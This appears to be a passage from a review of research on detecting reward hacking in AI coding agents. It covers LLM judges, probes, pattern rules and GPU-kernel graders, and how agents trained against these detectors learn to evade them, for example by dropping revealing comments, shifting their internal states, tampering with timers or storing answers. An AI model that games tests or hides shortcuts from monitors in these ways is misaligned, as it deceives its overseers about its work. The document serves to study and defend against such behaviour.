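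Deshpande and colleagues also found that the judges did worse on "semantic" hacks than on "syntactic" ones, while people did well on both. Roughly, a syntactic hack is visible in the form of the code or tests, while recognising a semantic one requires understanding what the work was supposed to achieve. Pattern detectors would probably do even worse than the judges on semantic hacks, but TRACE didn't test this, because all the automated detectors in the experiment were LLM judges.

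### How many false alarms reviewers face

Judges have done better on shortcuts that arose naturally. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a collection of 10,919 agent runs that includes 103 cases of unprompted reward hacking. The best judge, GPT-5, had an AUC of 0.96. It caught 87% of the hacks at a threshold that flagged 5% of benign runs, which is about as many as METR's staff could review during an evaluation. Hiding the agent's reasoning from the judges made little difference, presumably because the hack was usually visible in the code. However, METR had few suitable runs for this comparison.

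Some of the misses were basic. In one run, an agent asked to speed up a program altered the clock the grader used to time it, and called this a "performance trick" in a comment. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. A text rule that flags changes to the clock would have caught this hack.

The MALT test was also easier than real monitoring in two ways. METR found the hacks by looking for unusual scores, searching for keywords and using a model to sort runs, so the collection probably contains a disproportionate share of shortcuts that leave obvious traces. The main test also left out runs with other kinds of odd behaviour, so the judges only had to distinguish hacks from entirely benign runs.

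In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's tests with newer judges, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest judges caught nearly all the reward hacking. But the researchers had to sort through more false alarms as they tried to catch more of the misbehaviour. They concluded that the judges were not good enough for cases where a developer must catch almost all of it.

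OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a November 2026 news report apparently about this study, reports that GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking, but that there were 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. At that ratio, only 40% of flags are correct. A judge that catches 98% of shortcuts and flags 5% of honest runs would produce this ratio if about 3% of runs contained shortcuts.

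Raising the threshold reduces detection much more for some detectors than for others. When Jiang and colleagues raised the threshold of their 22-feature classifier until it flagged 0.1% of honest runs instead of 5%, the share of shortcuts it caught fell from 94% to 44%. For their combination of probes and text features, the same reduction in false alarms lowered the share caught only from 99.9% to 92%. Better detectors can therefore flag few honest runs and still catch most shortcuts, at least on familiar kinds of runs.

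Hall and Thompson found judges more useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. A developer who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them without reading every flag. If the judge catches a share d of shortcuts and flags a share f of honest runs, the share of runs that contain shortcuts is

(share flagged − f) ÷ (d − f).

If a judge with d = 0.98 and f = 0.05 flags 8% of runs, the estimated share of runs containing shortcuts is about 3.2%. This estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate, and would be 2.2% if f were really 0.06. The developer therefore needs to check the error rates on the same kind of work as the runs being monitored.

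### Why a fixed set cannot predict performance under pressure

Error rates can change even when no agent is trying to avoid the detector. The probe that scored 0.987 on the test runs of Jiang and colleagues fell to 0.634 in another coding environment, while a probe that scored 0.982 on the same runs fell only to 0.917. A developer who chose the probe with the higher original score would have picked the one that transferred much less well.

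A fixed collection also can't show how agents would adapt to a detector, because it contains only the shortcuts they took before the detector affected them. METR warns that accuracy on MALT may overstate how well judges would perform if models learned to hide their intentions better. Jiang and colleagues' collection has the same limitation. With read-only tests, their word-frequency classifier scored 0.967 and their 22-feature classifier scored 0.973. When the researchers later used each as a training penalty, the agent learned to evade the word-frequency classifier within 240 training steps but did not evade the 22-feature one.

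## Experiments that train an agent against its detector

The word-frequency classifier and the 22-feature classifier had almost the same AUC before training, so what each one measured is a better explanation than accuracy for why the agent evaded only one of them. Jiang and colleagues used each classifier as a penalty while training the small model Qwen3-8B in the setting with read-only tests. At every training step, the model made eight attempts at one of 200 programming problems. Its reward was R − λψ, the visible-test result minus λ times the classifier's score. The researchers told the model in its prompt that printing the expected outputs counted as success, so it began training with permission to take the shortcut that the penalty discouraged.

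Every 20 steps, the researchers also gave the agent 60 new problems, and GPT-5.4 judged the solutions that passed. Over the first 120 steps without a penalty, 85% of the passing solutions were shortcuts, and only 8% of all attempts were honest passes. The table shows the results for λ = 10, averaged over training runs that differed only in their random seeds.

| Detector used as the penalty | Shortcuts among passes, steps 20–120 | Shortcuts among passes, steps 140–240 | Honest passes per attempt, steps 140–240 | AUC on the agent's own passing attempts, steps 121–240 |
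|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 4.7% | 19.8% | 14.6% | 0.14 |
| 7 features of the solution | 10.5% | 4.7% | 32.4% | 0.99 |
| All 22 features | 2.5% | 1.2% | 33.3% | 0.98 |
| Probe of internal states | 1.5% | 0.5% | 24.5% | 0.89 |

### Comments and stored answers

The word-frequency penalty worked at first. But between steps 121 and 240, 46% of the agent's passing attempts in training were shortcuts, and the classifier's AUC on the passing attempts had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. The classifier scored 339 of the 344 shortcuts below 0.5.

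The agent had kept the shortcut and dropped the words that identified it. In the researchers' test collection, 93% of the shortcuts with read-only tests contained a comment that named the shortcut, so a word classifier could do well by relying on comments. A program runs equally well without them, and most of the later shortcuts had none. Such a comment would belong at the bottom of Bianco's pyramid with file hashes, because changing it takes almost no effort.

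Detectors that relied on other evidence still identified most of the same 344 shortcuts, because removing a comment leaves the stored answer in place. A probe not used in this training flagged 96% of them, and the seven-feature classifier scored 89% of them above 0.5.

The averages combine very different training runs. A few runs produced most of the shortcuts, and the 19.8% in the table has a 95% interval of 0.5% to 47.6%. Some agents trained against the word classifier probably stayed mostly honest for all 240 steps.

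When the 22-feature classifier supplied the penalty, the agent produced few shortcuts and more honest passes than with the probe. This is the best result for a pattern detector in any of these experiments, but the structural features don't explain it. With read-only tests, the 15 features that describe the test file never vary, so the classifier used the same seven features as the seven-feature classifier, with different weights.

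The seven-feature penalty did let more shortcuts through in the first 120 steps. But its AUC on the agent's attempts stayed at about 0.98, so the agent hadn't learned to disguise them, and their share later fell. The interval for the penalty's 10.5% is also wide, from 2.3% to 24.7%. These results are weak evidence that a larger set of features resists evasion better, and stronger evidence that an agent can drop comments more easily than it can hide the answers a hard-coded solution must contain. The median example shows that hiding those answers is possible, but the agents rarely managed it in 240 steps.

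### Penalties that are too small or fall on honest work

A shortcut can persist even when the detector catches it. Jiang and colleagues tested smaller penalties on agents whose training included extra problems with wrong visible tests, which only a shortcut could pass. With λ = 0.5, their probe gave passing shortcuts an average score of 0.88, so these shortcuts still earned an average of 1 − 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.56. Failed attempts earned about −0.08, so the agent had no need to hide its shortcuts. Between steps 140 and 240, 95% of passing solutions on the extra problems were shortcuts, although the probe's AUC on the agent's own passing attempts was 1.00.

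With the weight λ = 1, a passing shortcut earned about 0.11 and a failure about −0.05. Shortcuts made up 30% of passes over the first 120 steps and none between steps 260 and 360. The researchers also tried a self-report probe, which reads the model's internal states after asking it whether it responded truthfully. With this probe at the same weight, 51% of passes between steps 260 and 360 were still shortcuts, with an interval from 18% to 84%. At λ = 0.5 the self-report probe did better, and the researchers could not explain the reversal.

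Large penalties can also make agents stop submitting code. With λ = 10, a self-report probe that the researchers had trained on incomplete labels penalized honest passing solutions by an average of 1.99 late in the first 120 steps, about twice the reward for passing. The share of empty solutions rose from 41% at step 120 to 90% at step 360. By then, only 2% of attempts were honest passes and none were shortcuts, so a developer who tracked only shortcuts would have called this a success. After the researchers retrained the probe on complete labels, 26% of attempts were honest passes between steps 260 and 360.

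Raising the weight λ would have pushed the agent further towards shortcuts, because the word classifier had come to give most shortcuts lower scores than honest solutions. A weight of 10 already amounts to a fine of nine times the reward, but in Hochberg's model a fine deters concealed cheating only if the monitor flags it more often than honest work.

### An agent that discovers the shortcut by itself

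Experiments that give the agent permission to cheat are somewhat artificial. In the coding experiments by Wong and colleagues, neither the prompt nor any earlier training encouraged the agent to cheat. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming exercises for 400 steps, with 256 attempts per step. A flaw in the environment let a submission replace the function that runs the tests. In all ten training runs without a monitor, the agent discovered the flaw and came to exploit it more often than it solved problems.

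The researchers then subtracted the full reward for passing whenever a monitor flagged an attempt. They tried two monitors, a probe trained on examples of deception unrelated to programming and an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B. With either monitor, most training runs still ended in reward hacking. The agents also solved fewer problems than agents trained in an environment without the flaw.

Agents evaded the probe in two stages. They first adopted shortcuts that the probe already tended to miss. Once these were common, the agents' internal states also changed, so that the probe scored the same text lower than it would have from the original model's states. The change was largest at the layer the probe was reading and smaller at a nearby layer. The agents learned to evade the probe using only its effect on their rewards, much as Christodorescu and Jha worked out virus signatures using only yes-or-no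 verdicts.

Agents trained against the judge wrote more text that made the shortcut look innocent. An explanation followed the code in 29% of their shortcuts, compared with 5% when there was no monitor. Labeled printouts of test results rose from 5% to 21%. The judge missed shortcuts with these features more often, but the correlations with detection were tiny (about −0.03). Misses were most strongly associated with answers that start directly with code, and those became less common under the judge. These habits therefore account for only a small part of what the judge missed.

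Accuracy before training didn't predict which judge would work better in training. GLM 5.1, the more capable model, and Qwen3 235B were about equally accurate on a validation set (85.2% and 85.7%), but agents trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for agents trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before answering improved Qwen3's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM's.

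### Random errors and shared blind spots

Wong and colleagues tested whether the pattern of a monitor's errors matters by simulating monitors that had access to the ground truth but gave the wrong verdict at random. An agent can't learn to exploit such errors, because no change in its code makes a miss more likely. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than the real probe and judge, even when the real monitors were at least as accurate.

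The rewards help explain this. Valid code earned 0.5, a pass earned another 3, and a flag subtracted 3. With 90% accuracy, a shortcut goes unflagged one time in ten, so it earns 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An agent that can solve 35% of the problems averages 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 from honest attempts, after the false-alarm penalty, so honest work earns more on average. A shortcut still earns more on any problem the agent has less than a 20% chance of solving. This cutoff resembles the threshold belief in Hochberg's model.

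Apart from the advantage of random errors, the simulated monitors also caught more shortcuts. A simulated monitor with 70% accuracy catches 70% of shortcuts. On the validation set, the real judge caught 67% and the real probe only 51%, because their thresholds kept false alarms low. At those error rates, the average reward under the probe would be about 1.97 for a shortcut and 1.26 for an honest attempt, so hacking would be rewarded more even if the agent never learned to evade the probe. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of random errors from the effect of catching more shortcuts.

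A separate check shows more directly that agents learned to exploit the judge's errors. In three of the training runs against Qwen3 235B, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. On the same attempts, three judges that had played no part in training also did worse: DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 34% of its accuracy, Kimi K2.5 lost 33% and GLM 5.1 lost 30%. The agents must therefore have exploited weaknesses that all four judges shared. The intervals are wide, and the researchers suggest that stronger judges or better prompts might not have shared these weaknesses.

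This is a problem for a divergence test that uses a second judge as the independent monitor. The word-frequency experiment was more encouraging because the unused probe read internal states, which the agent had no incentive to change.

### How hard to push

A developer must also decide how much the monitor's verdict affects the reward. Wong and colleagues measured this effect as the average size of the penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps. They varied the size of the penalty, the threshold for a flag, and whether the penalty was fixed, proportional to the monitor's score, or replaced by screening.

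Stronger signals suppressed hacking (correlation −0.65). With probes, stronger signals were also associated with larger shifts in the agent's internal states, but that correlation was much weaker (−0.24). When the penalty was small or the monitor rarely fired, agents took the shortcut without evading the monitor, as Qwen3-8B did with λ = 0.5.

The strongest setting used a proportional penalty worth up to twice the reward for passing. In 40% of those training runs, the agent stopped attempting the problems. It typically submitted a few lines of valid but useless code, which earned the 0.5 reward and almost no penalty. The researchers count this as evasion because the agent's internal states had shifted a great deal. For a developer, the result is much like the empty solutions in the previous experiment, since the agent cheats little but does no useful work.

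Screening with a probe avoided the shift in internal states, but agents still took the shortcuts that the probe missed. Screening with a judge had no benefit. Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten training runs. An attempt didn't count as a hack if it replaced the tests but also solved the problem, or if it tried to replace the tests and failed. These attempts stayed in the training data, so agents kept replacing the tests more often. Labels that count only successful shortcuts caused similar problems for the detectors in the previous section.

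In one training run with a probe set to flag a lot of work, the agent never hacked. The probe wrongly flagged about 60% of the agent's attempts early on, but over 400 steps the agent's internal states shifted and the flags almost disappeared. An honest agent can also learn to avoid a detector, so neither a fall in flags nor a shift in internal states proves that an agent is concealing a shortcut.

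### Why an earlier probe penalty succeeded

In December 2025, the same three researchers had reported a much better result in an earlier version of the coding environment. A probe penalty almost eliminated hacking, with no more than three shortcuts in any training run. Several differences between the experiments could explain the change.

The most likely explanation is the difference in the probes' training data. The 2025 probe was trained on shortcuts by agents that had already learned to hack similar environments, and its AUC was 0.99. The naive probe of 2026 was trained on unrelated examples of deception and had an AUC of 0.84 on the coding task. Wong and colleagues tested this explanation fairly directly by also training a probe on shortcuts from three of their own unmonitored training runs. This probe again suppressed hacking. When they repeated those three runs with the probe as a penalty,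 the agents' internal states didn't shift either. In seven runs with new seeds, the states did shift, by at least as much as with the naive probe.

The 2025 experiment was also smaller, with three 200-step training runs per method instead of ten 400-step runs. If a third of all training runs would eventually end in hacking, three runs would all stay clean about 30% of the time, so a smaller experiment can miss the hacking. Screening with perfect labels, for example, left only 0.9% hacking in 2025 but failed in four of ten training runs in 2026.

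The comparison between real and simulated monitors also changed direction. In 2025, a probe with only 80% accuracy during training did better than a simulated monitor with 90% accuracy. Accuracy alone doesn't show which kinds of errors a monitor makes. Systematic errors may be harmless or even useful if the false alarms fall on attempts that resemble shortcuts, but they become a problem when the monitor misses shortcuts that the agent can easily produce more of.

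### 266 training runs and two ways to read them

Most of these comparisons rest on about ten training runs each. Hochberg reanalysed a larger set of 266 runs that Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues had released with *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). They had trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to write code that passes one visible test, while other tests stayed hidden, and had applied penalties based on probes meant to detect deception. The gap between the share of solutions that pass the visible test and the share that pass every test roughly measures shortcuts, though honest mistakes also add to it.

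A low probe score did not indicate honest code. In 119 of the 266 training runs, the probe gave the trained model's states an average score of 0.1 or less, but 75 of those 119 runs (63%) had a gap of more than 10 percentage points. Across all 266 runs, 56% had a gap that large.

Hochberg then used the same probe's scores on the same text as read by the model before training. This check flagged another 52 training runs, 42 of which had gaps above 10 points. Of the 67 runs left, 33 still had gaps above 10 points. The check can reveal that training has changed the internal states the probe reads, but it can't reveal a shortcut that the probe would have missed from the start.

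The cut-off of 0.1 exaggerates the problem somewhat. For four of the six combinations of model and probe, it excluded all the training runs that had stayed closest to the original model, and those runs had small gaps. When Hochberg set a separate cut-off for each combination, using those closest runs as the standard, the second check was more useful, reducing the share of clean-looking runs with gaps above 30 points from 74 of 168 to 21 of 100.

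None of this means that the penalties made cheating more common. Gaps above 30 points became steadily rarer as the penalty rose.

| Weight of the penalty | Training runs | Gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 21 (72%) |
| 1 | 86 | 46 (53%) |
| 3 | 90 | 31 (34%) |
| 10 | 90 | 13 (14%) |

A penalty can therefore reduce cheating while making the monitor bad at finding the cheating that remains. Hochberg also compared 176 pairs of training runs that differed only in the penalty's weight. In 107 pairs, the run with the higher weight had a lower probe score, but in 45 of those 107, its share of solutions that passed every test was no higher. A developer who chose between these models by probe score would often have picked one that was no better at the task.

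The penalties applied from the start of training, so the data don't show what happens when a developer adds a penalty after discovering a shortcut. A low score on the trained model also isn't necessarily a response to the probe, because Taufeeque and colleagues had found that a model's internal states can change during training without any penalty.

### When agents became honest and when they concealed

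How much training changes the model's behaviour seems to matter as much as the penalty. Developers often limit this change with KL regularisation, a term in the reward that discourages the model from departing from its original behaviour. In Hochberg's reanalysis, 33 training runs passed both checks but had gaps above 10 points, and all of them used weak regularisation. None of the 27 runs that passed both checks with stronger regularisation had such a gap, because those agents had less freedom to learn the shortcut or a disguise for it.

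Cundy and Gleave reached a similar conclusion with a different kind of training in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025). As Hochberg summarises it, they penalised language models for responses that a lie detector flagged. With a less accurate detector, the models learned to evade it and deceived in more than 85% of responses. With a more accurate detector or stronger regularisation, they became honest. The experiment tested deceptive answers, not code, but it supports the idea that the detector has to catch enough of the behaviour before evasion becomes established.

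Agents also cheat less when honest work has a good chance of success. Wong and colleagues replaced their hard problems with easier ones, which raised the untrained model's solve rate from 20% to 49%. Without a monitor, the share of training runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Training for twice as long on the easier problems changed the results very little. The theory also predicts less cheating on easier problems, since a shortcut gains less when the agent could have earned the reward honestly.

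Better monitors and easier problems also helped outside programming, but not always. Wong and colleagues combined several improvements in a medical chat task where the model had learned to agree with patients' wrong guesses, and this behaviour fell to about the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. In a biography-writing task, an improved judge cut the rate at which the model padded its text with invented facts by 86 percentage points, while an improved probe cut it by only 9. The probe caught 30% of the padded biographies that appeared during training.

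Obvious shortcuts may be the easiest to train away. Hochberg describes an Anthropic experiment in which models had learned to hack coding environments used to train Claude. Penalising the hacks with a classifier prevented the hacking and its spread to wider misbehaviour, but those hacks were easy to detect. In another Anthropic experiment, a model earned rewards for inserting hidden security flaws into code. It evaded a monitor that read only its code and another that read its code and reasoning. When both monitors were used, its reasoning no longer helped it escape detection.

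Penalties can also affect evidence that the monitor never used. In a 2025 experiment that Hochberg recounts, researchers penalised a reasoning model when a second model detected cheating in its written thoughts. After prolonged training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intent. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) examines penalties that depend only on a model's output. According to Wong and colleagues, its results suggest that these penalties may also make the written reasoning less informative. A developer who penalises shortcuts with a text rule therefore can't assume that the agent's reasoning remains a reliable independent check. Wong and colleagues couldn't test this because their agents answered without written reasoning.

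All the coding experiments described in detail here used small models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The largest was Qwen3-14B, which Jiang and colleagues trained for 120 steps. A probe penalty reduced the share of its passing solutions that used shortcuts from 96% to 4%. The researchers warn that more capable models, or models trained for much longer, might evade their detectors sooner. They also didn't test their detectors against anyone deliberately designing code to defeat them.

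In each environment, the researchers knew the shortcut in advance and could check whether the agent took it, whereas developers often discover a shortcut only after an agent has used it and may not have reliable labels for its variants. Training was also short. Most of Jiang and Wong's runs stopped after 120 to 400 steps, and the longest, on the easier problems, lasted 800. In Hochberg's simulations, concealed cheating that started out rare could take a long time to spread. If the same holds for language models, 240 clean steps are weak evidence that a disguise the agent has barely begun to try won't spread later.

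## What has been observed in GPU-code training and in working agents

Developers who train models to write GPU code have usually discovered the shortcuts during training. Several have published both their detection rules and the shortcuts they found, so pattern detectors in ordinary training are unusually well documented here. The evidence is less controlled than in the experiments above, but some of the models are much larger, and the flaws in the graders were real mistakes.

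### The task and its reward

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many calculations at once, and a kernel is a small program that runs on it. Most machine-learning code relies on ready-made kernels from PyTorch, a software library. In the usual exercise, a model receives a short PyTorch program and must replace some or all of it with its own kernels that give the same outputs in less time. Many teams use KernelBench, a set of 250 such problems that cover single operations (level 1), sequences of operations (level 2) and whole neural networks (level 3).

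Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe how the company Makora trained OpenAI's GPT-5 for this task. A submission earns nothing if it fails to compile or gives wrong outputs. Otherwise it earns

reward = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(speedup − 0.8)),

where the speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the submission's. A correct kernel that is as fast as the baseline earns 0.55, and one that is twice as fast earns 0.77.

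A model that can't write a working kernel can still score about 0.55 by calling the original PyTorch routine, if that runs as fast as the baseline. Held-out tests don't catch this, because the routine gives the right answer for every input. To check whether the submission contains a kernel that does the computation, the developer has to examine the code or record what happens inside it as it runs.

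### Six hacks and the checks that catch them

Tehrani and colleagues identified six types of hack. The table orders them by how much a check has to establish to catch them. Tehrani and colleagues list them in a different order, and the table's order doesn't show which appeared first.

| What the submission does | Makora's name | Least demanding check that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| Calls the original routine and defines no kernel | Baseline kernel | Presence: the code defines a kernel |
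| Defines a kernel and never uses it | Forgotten kernel | Reachability: the code that the grader calls leads to the kernel |
| Uses the kernel only in a branch that never runs | Ghost optimization | Execution: the kernel runs |
| Runs a kernel and ignores its result | Unused output | Useful work: the result affects the output |
| Runs a kernel that only copies the original routine's answer | Identity kernel | Useful work: the kernel does part of the calculation |
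| Runs kernels that add zero or multiply by one | No-op kernel | Useful work: the kernel does part of the calculation |

Makora's own pattern detector covers the first two rows. It turns the submission into a syntax tree, starts at the part that the grader calls, and collects every name mentioned there. It then looks up the definition of each name, collects the names mentioned in those definitions, and continues until it finds no new ones. If no kernel is among the collected names, the reward is zero.

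A kernel in a branch that never runs passes this check because the kernel's name still appears in the code. In Makora's example, a condition that is always true sends every call to PyTorch's version. Whether a branch ever runs is a semantic property, so by Rice's theorem no inspection of the tree can determine it for every program. A log of the kernels executed would show whether the kernel ran during that execution.

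The last three hacks would pass even that check. To catch an ignored result, a developer could alter the kernel's result and see whether the final output changes. This wouldn't catch a kernel that copies the right answer, because the output depends on the copy. To catch that one, the developer would have to work out which part of the calculation the kernel performed.

Makora leaves these cases to an LLM judge, GPT-5, which reads every submission that passes the reachability check. The judge's prompt lists the known hacks and includes a label for unfamiliar ones. Makora was also training a version of GPT-5, so the judge may have shared some of the trained model's blind spots. After training, the model wrote correct kernels for 77.0% of 264 problems on the first attempt, up from 43.7%. However, any hack that both checks missed would count as correct.

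Makora also built a tool that lets the model test a kernel before submitting it. If the tool detects a hack, it returns the reason and a way to avoid the problem. This helps a model that triggers the detector by accident, but it also reveals much more about the detector than a yes-or-no verdict would. The model used its tools only after training, so the explanations didn't affect what it learned.

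### Banned words

Some developers have used much simpler rules. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming language. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speedup, so a copy of the original routine that ran at the same speed scored 1.3. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often got this score in one of three ways, and the researchers banned certain words to stop each one.

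| Shortcut | Words that reduced the reward to zero |
|---|---|
| Copy the PyTorch routine | `torch.nn` or `torch.nn.functional` |
| Fall back on PyTorch when a faulty kernel fails | `try` or `except` |
| Inherit the routine from the original program | `pass` |

Two of these rules ban words that have ordinary uses. Programmers use `try` and `except` to handle errors, and `pass` is Python's instruction to do nothing. If the rule against `pass` is a plain text search, it would also reject a correct kernel with the comment "forward pass", the standard term for running data through a neural network. At least one of the programs that the model had to rewrite contained that phrase. A model that does the work itself can easily learn to avoid such words, but so can a model that copies, if it has another way to call the routine.

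Baronio and colleagues think the small model cheated because the problems were too hard for it. They compared sixteen attempts at each problem. If fifteen fail and one copies the original, the copy gets an advantage of about +3.9, whatever its reward, so training strongly favours copying. They therefore switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, which could earn some rewards without cheating.

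The larger model still took shortcuts on level 2, where the aim is to fuse several operations into one kernel. It fused the operations that need little computation and left the compute-intensive one, such as a convolution (the main calculation in many image-processing networks), to PyTorch. The researchers then gave zero reward to code that used any of PyTorch's functional operators.

### Kernels that never ran

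According to *DR. KERNEL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the developers of an earlier model, AutoTriton, used a presence check, giving zero reward to code without the marker that declares a kernel in Triton, a simpler GPU language. The trained model sometimes passed this check by including the marker and a kernel that its code never called. When Liu and colleagues tested the released model on level 1 problems, about 10% of its submissions were hacks.

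One hacked kernel also skipped the real calculation in the mode the timer used, much as some malware behaves differently when it detects a sandbox. Liu and colleagues therefore built a grader that records each Triton kernel as it starts and times the submission in both of PyTorch's modes. A submission that runs no Triton kernel in either mode counts as incorrect.

They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with and without this check and judged both versions by the same strict standard. Without the check, the model stopped improving after about 50 steps. This is one of the few controlled comparisons in work on GPU code, and it shows that the check helped the model learn to write valid kernels. It doesn't show which shortcuts the check prevented or whether new ones replaced them.

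With the check in place, hacks by a 14-billion-parameter model fell from about 20% to about 3% of level 2 submissions during training. On level 1 the rate was 1.7%. But Liu and colleagues appear to have measured these rates with the same check that determined the reward, so a kernel that ran but only copied the answer would have passed the check and not been counted as a hack. The fall is good evidence that the model produced fewer kernels that never ran, but much weaker evidence that the last three hacks in Makora's list became less common.

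### How much of the work a kernel has to do

Even when the model's kernels ran, they often replaced only a trivial step. In one submission, the kernel accounted for 0.014% of the GPU's running time, and PyTorch did the rest. Liu and colleagues call this "lazy optimization". AutoTriton's level 2 results show the effect. 30.6% of its submissions were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

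To discourage this, the researchers added a measure of work to the reward. For a correct submission it became

reward = 1 + speedup + share,

where the speedup counts up to a maximum of 3 and the share is the fraction of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels. The trivial kernel gained only 0.00014 from the new term. A better submission, whose kernels took up 86.15% of the time, gained 0.86. The researchers also screened the training data, dropping submissions with a share below 30% and keeping all those above 40%. Together these changes raised the number of kernels that were at least 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch, which steadier training alone had not done.

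The share counts the kernel's running time whether or not the kernel does useful work. Suppose a submission calls the original routine and adds a pointless kernel that takes just as long. The share rises from 0 to 0.5, but the speedup falls from 1 to 0.5, so the reward stays the same and gives no incentive to waste time. The screening step, however, uses only the share, so it would keep this submission.

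Researchers also disagree about whether a trivial kernel is a shortcut. Baronio and colleagues count it as reward hacking, while Liu and colleagues treat it as a separate problem. The submission with the 86.15% share still used an existing library for a convolution. The model had tried to write its own during training, but the library's version is so well optimised that a small model struggles to match it. Using the library was arguably good engineering, but a ban on PyTorch operators like the one in *Kevin* would probably have reduced the reward to zero.

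A more recent grader, described in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), uses a different threshold. It rejects a KernelBench submission that leaves every operation to existing libraries, but not one that leaves only some. This is one of five rules it applies to the syntax tree. The others require a CUDA kernel and prohibit tampering with the grader, changing the inputs, and doing work that the timer might not measure. The grader also protects the reference answer and the numerical precision settings while the code runs.

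### Shortcuts that fool the timer

A submission can contain a genuine kernel that does all the work and still cheat by making the work appear faster than it was. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this in 82 of 250 implementations (32.8%) produced by its training. A GPU can process several queues of work, called streams, at once, but the KernelBench timer measured only the main one. The 82 implementations put work on other streams, so the timer stopped before the work was finished, and the average speedup appeared to be about 18 times.

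None of the checks in the table of six hacks would catch this, because the kernels were present, ran and did useful work. Li and colleagues report that instructions in the prompt had not been enough to stop the hack. They changed the timer to wait for every stream. In their final results, the average speedup is 3.12 times and the median is 1.42 times.

They also describe three other types. Some submissions reduced the size of the problem, some stored answers and returned them later, and some returned an object that postponed the calculation until the correctness check, after the timer had stopped. GitHub users discovered this last type.

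Li and colleagues then built something close to a signature database, with a model in place of exact matching. Whenever the reward jumps, a second model checks the code for cheating, given the three most similar cases from a growing collection of known hacks. The model can catch variants that a fixed string would miss, but a hack that produces only a modest false speedup may never trigger the check.

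The largest count of timing hacks and related shortcuts comes from NVIDIA. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran teams of AI agents on the benchmark's 235 kernel problems. They rejected 589 submissions for reward hacking, or 14.5% of a total that works out to about 4,060.

| Type of shortcut | Rejected submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with lower precision than the problem requires | 259 | 6.4% |
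| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Doing work on a stream that the timer doesn't record | 100 | 2.5% |
| Storing a correct answer and returning it while the timer runs | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other types (by subtraction) | 29 | 0.7% |

Lowering precision is the most common type and also the most debatable. It makes a calculation faster and slightly less exact, and some problems don't need full precision. Lin and colleagues allow it when the inputs and outputs have the right format and the errors are small enough. This type makes up 44% of the rejections, so a stricter or looser tolerance would change the 14.5% considerably.

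Several of their checks don't depend on how the code is written. The grader detects tampering with the clock by comparing the location of the timing functions in memory before and after the run. It also changes the inputs between runs, so a stored answer will be wrong. An LLM judge reads the source code for types of shortcut that are harder to test this way. Some submissions got past the judge by including precompiled machine code encoded as text. As with an encrypted virus, reading the text doesn't reveal what the code does, but the grader's other checks still apply when it runs.

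The benchmark also checks submissions against a physical limit. For each problem, Lin and colleagues estimate the shortest possible running time (0.06 milliseconds for one problem) from the number of calculations, the amount of data to move and the chip's maximum speed. If a submission appears faster than this limit, they inspect it for cheating and also check the estimate, because a clever kernel can sometimes skip work that the estimate assumes is necessary. Rewriting the code can't hide an impossible running time. But the check misses false speedups that stay within the limit, and the typical submission was still much slower than the limit.

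Some of these safeguards penalise honest work. Lin and colleagues banned extra streams, although legitimate kernels sometimes use them to run faster. They accepted this drawback because they expect the heavy calculations in language models to gain little from extra streams.

The way the agents worked could also favor shortcuts that the detector missed, even though nobody was training the models. After each round, the next group of agents received the submissions that had passed every check and could build on them, so a shortcut that the grader missed could spread from one round to the next. The researchers reviewed the candidates for the final baselines by hand, which limits this risk for those kernels but not for the rounds that produced them.

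### Replies to a rule and later discoveries

When developers in these accounts find a new shortcut after writing a rule, the rule may have caused it, much as each new antivirus rule led virus writers to a new disguise, or the developers may have found it simply because they kept looking. To show that the rule caused the change, a researcher would have to train comparable models with and without the rule and find that the new shortcut becomes more common only with it. Jiang and colleagues came close to this with their word-frequency penalty, since they could compare its results with those of training under no penalty and under other detectors.

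The AutoTriton case is the strongest candidate in GPU code. A kernel that never runs doesn't improve correctness or speed, but it satisfies a rule that requires the marker. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model included it for that reason. However, requests to write a Triton kernel could have the same effect, because a model can imitate the form of an answer it can't produce. Separating the two explanations would require a version of AutoTriton trained without the rule.

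In *Kevin*, the larger model could likewise have written trivial kernels because of the ban on copying, since they let it keep most of the original routine while still writing a kernel. But Baronio and colleagues had also changed the model, and a more capable model might have fused the easy operations and left the hard one unchanged under any rules.

The evidence from *CUDA-L1* is weaker still. The model may have begun producing the postponed calculations before outside users noticed them, perhaps even before Li and colleagues repaired the timer. The counts in *SOL-ExecBench* come from a grader whose designers had already learned from earlier hacks, so they don't show how the mix of hacks changed as the defences improved. Makora's six types form a progression only when someone sorts them by the check each one requires.

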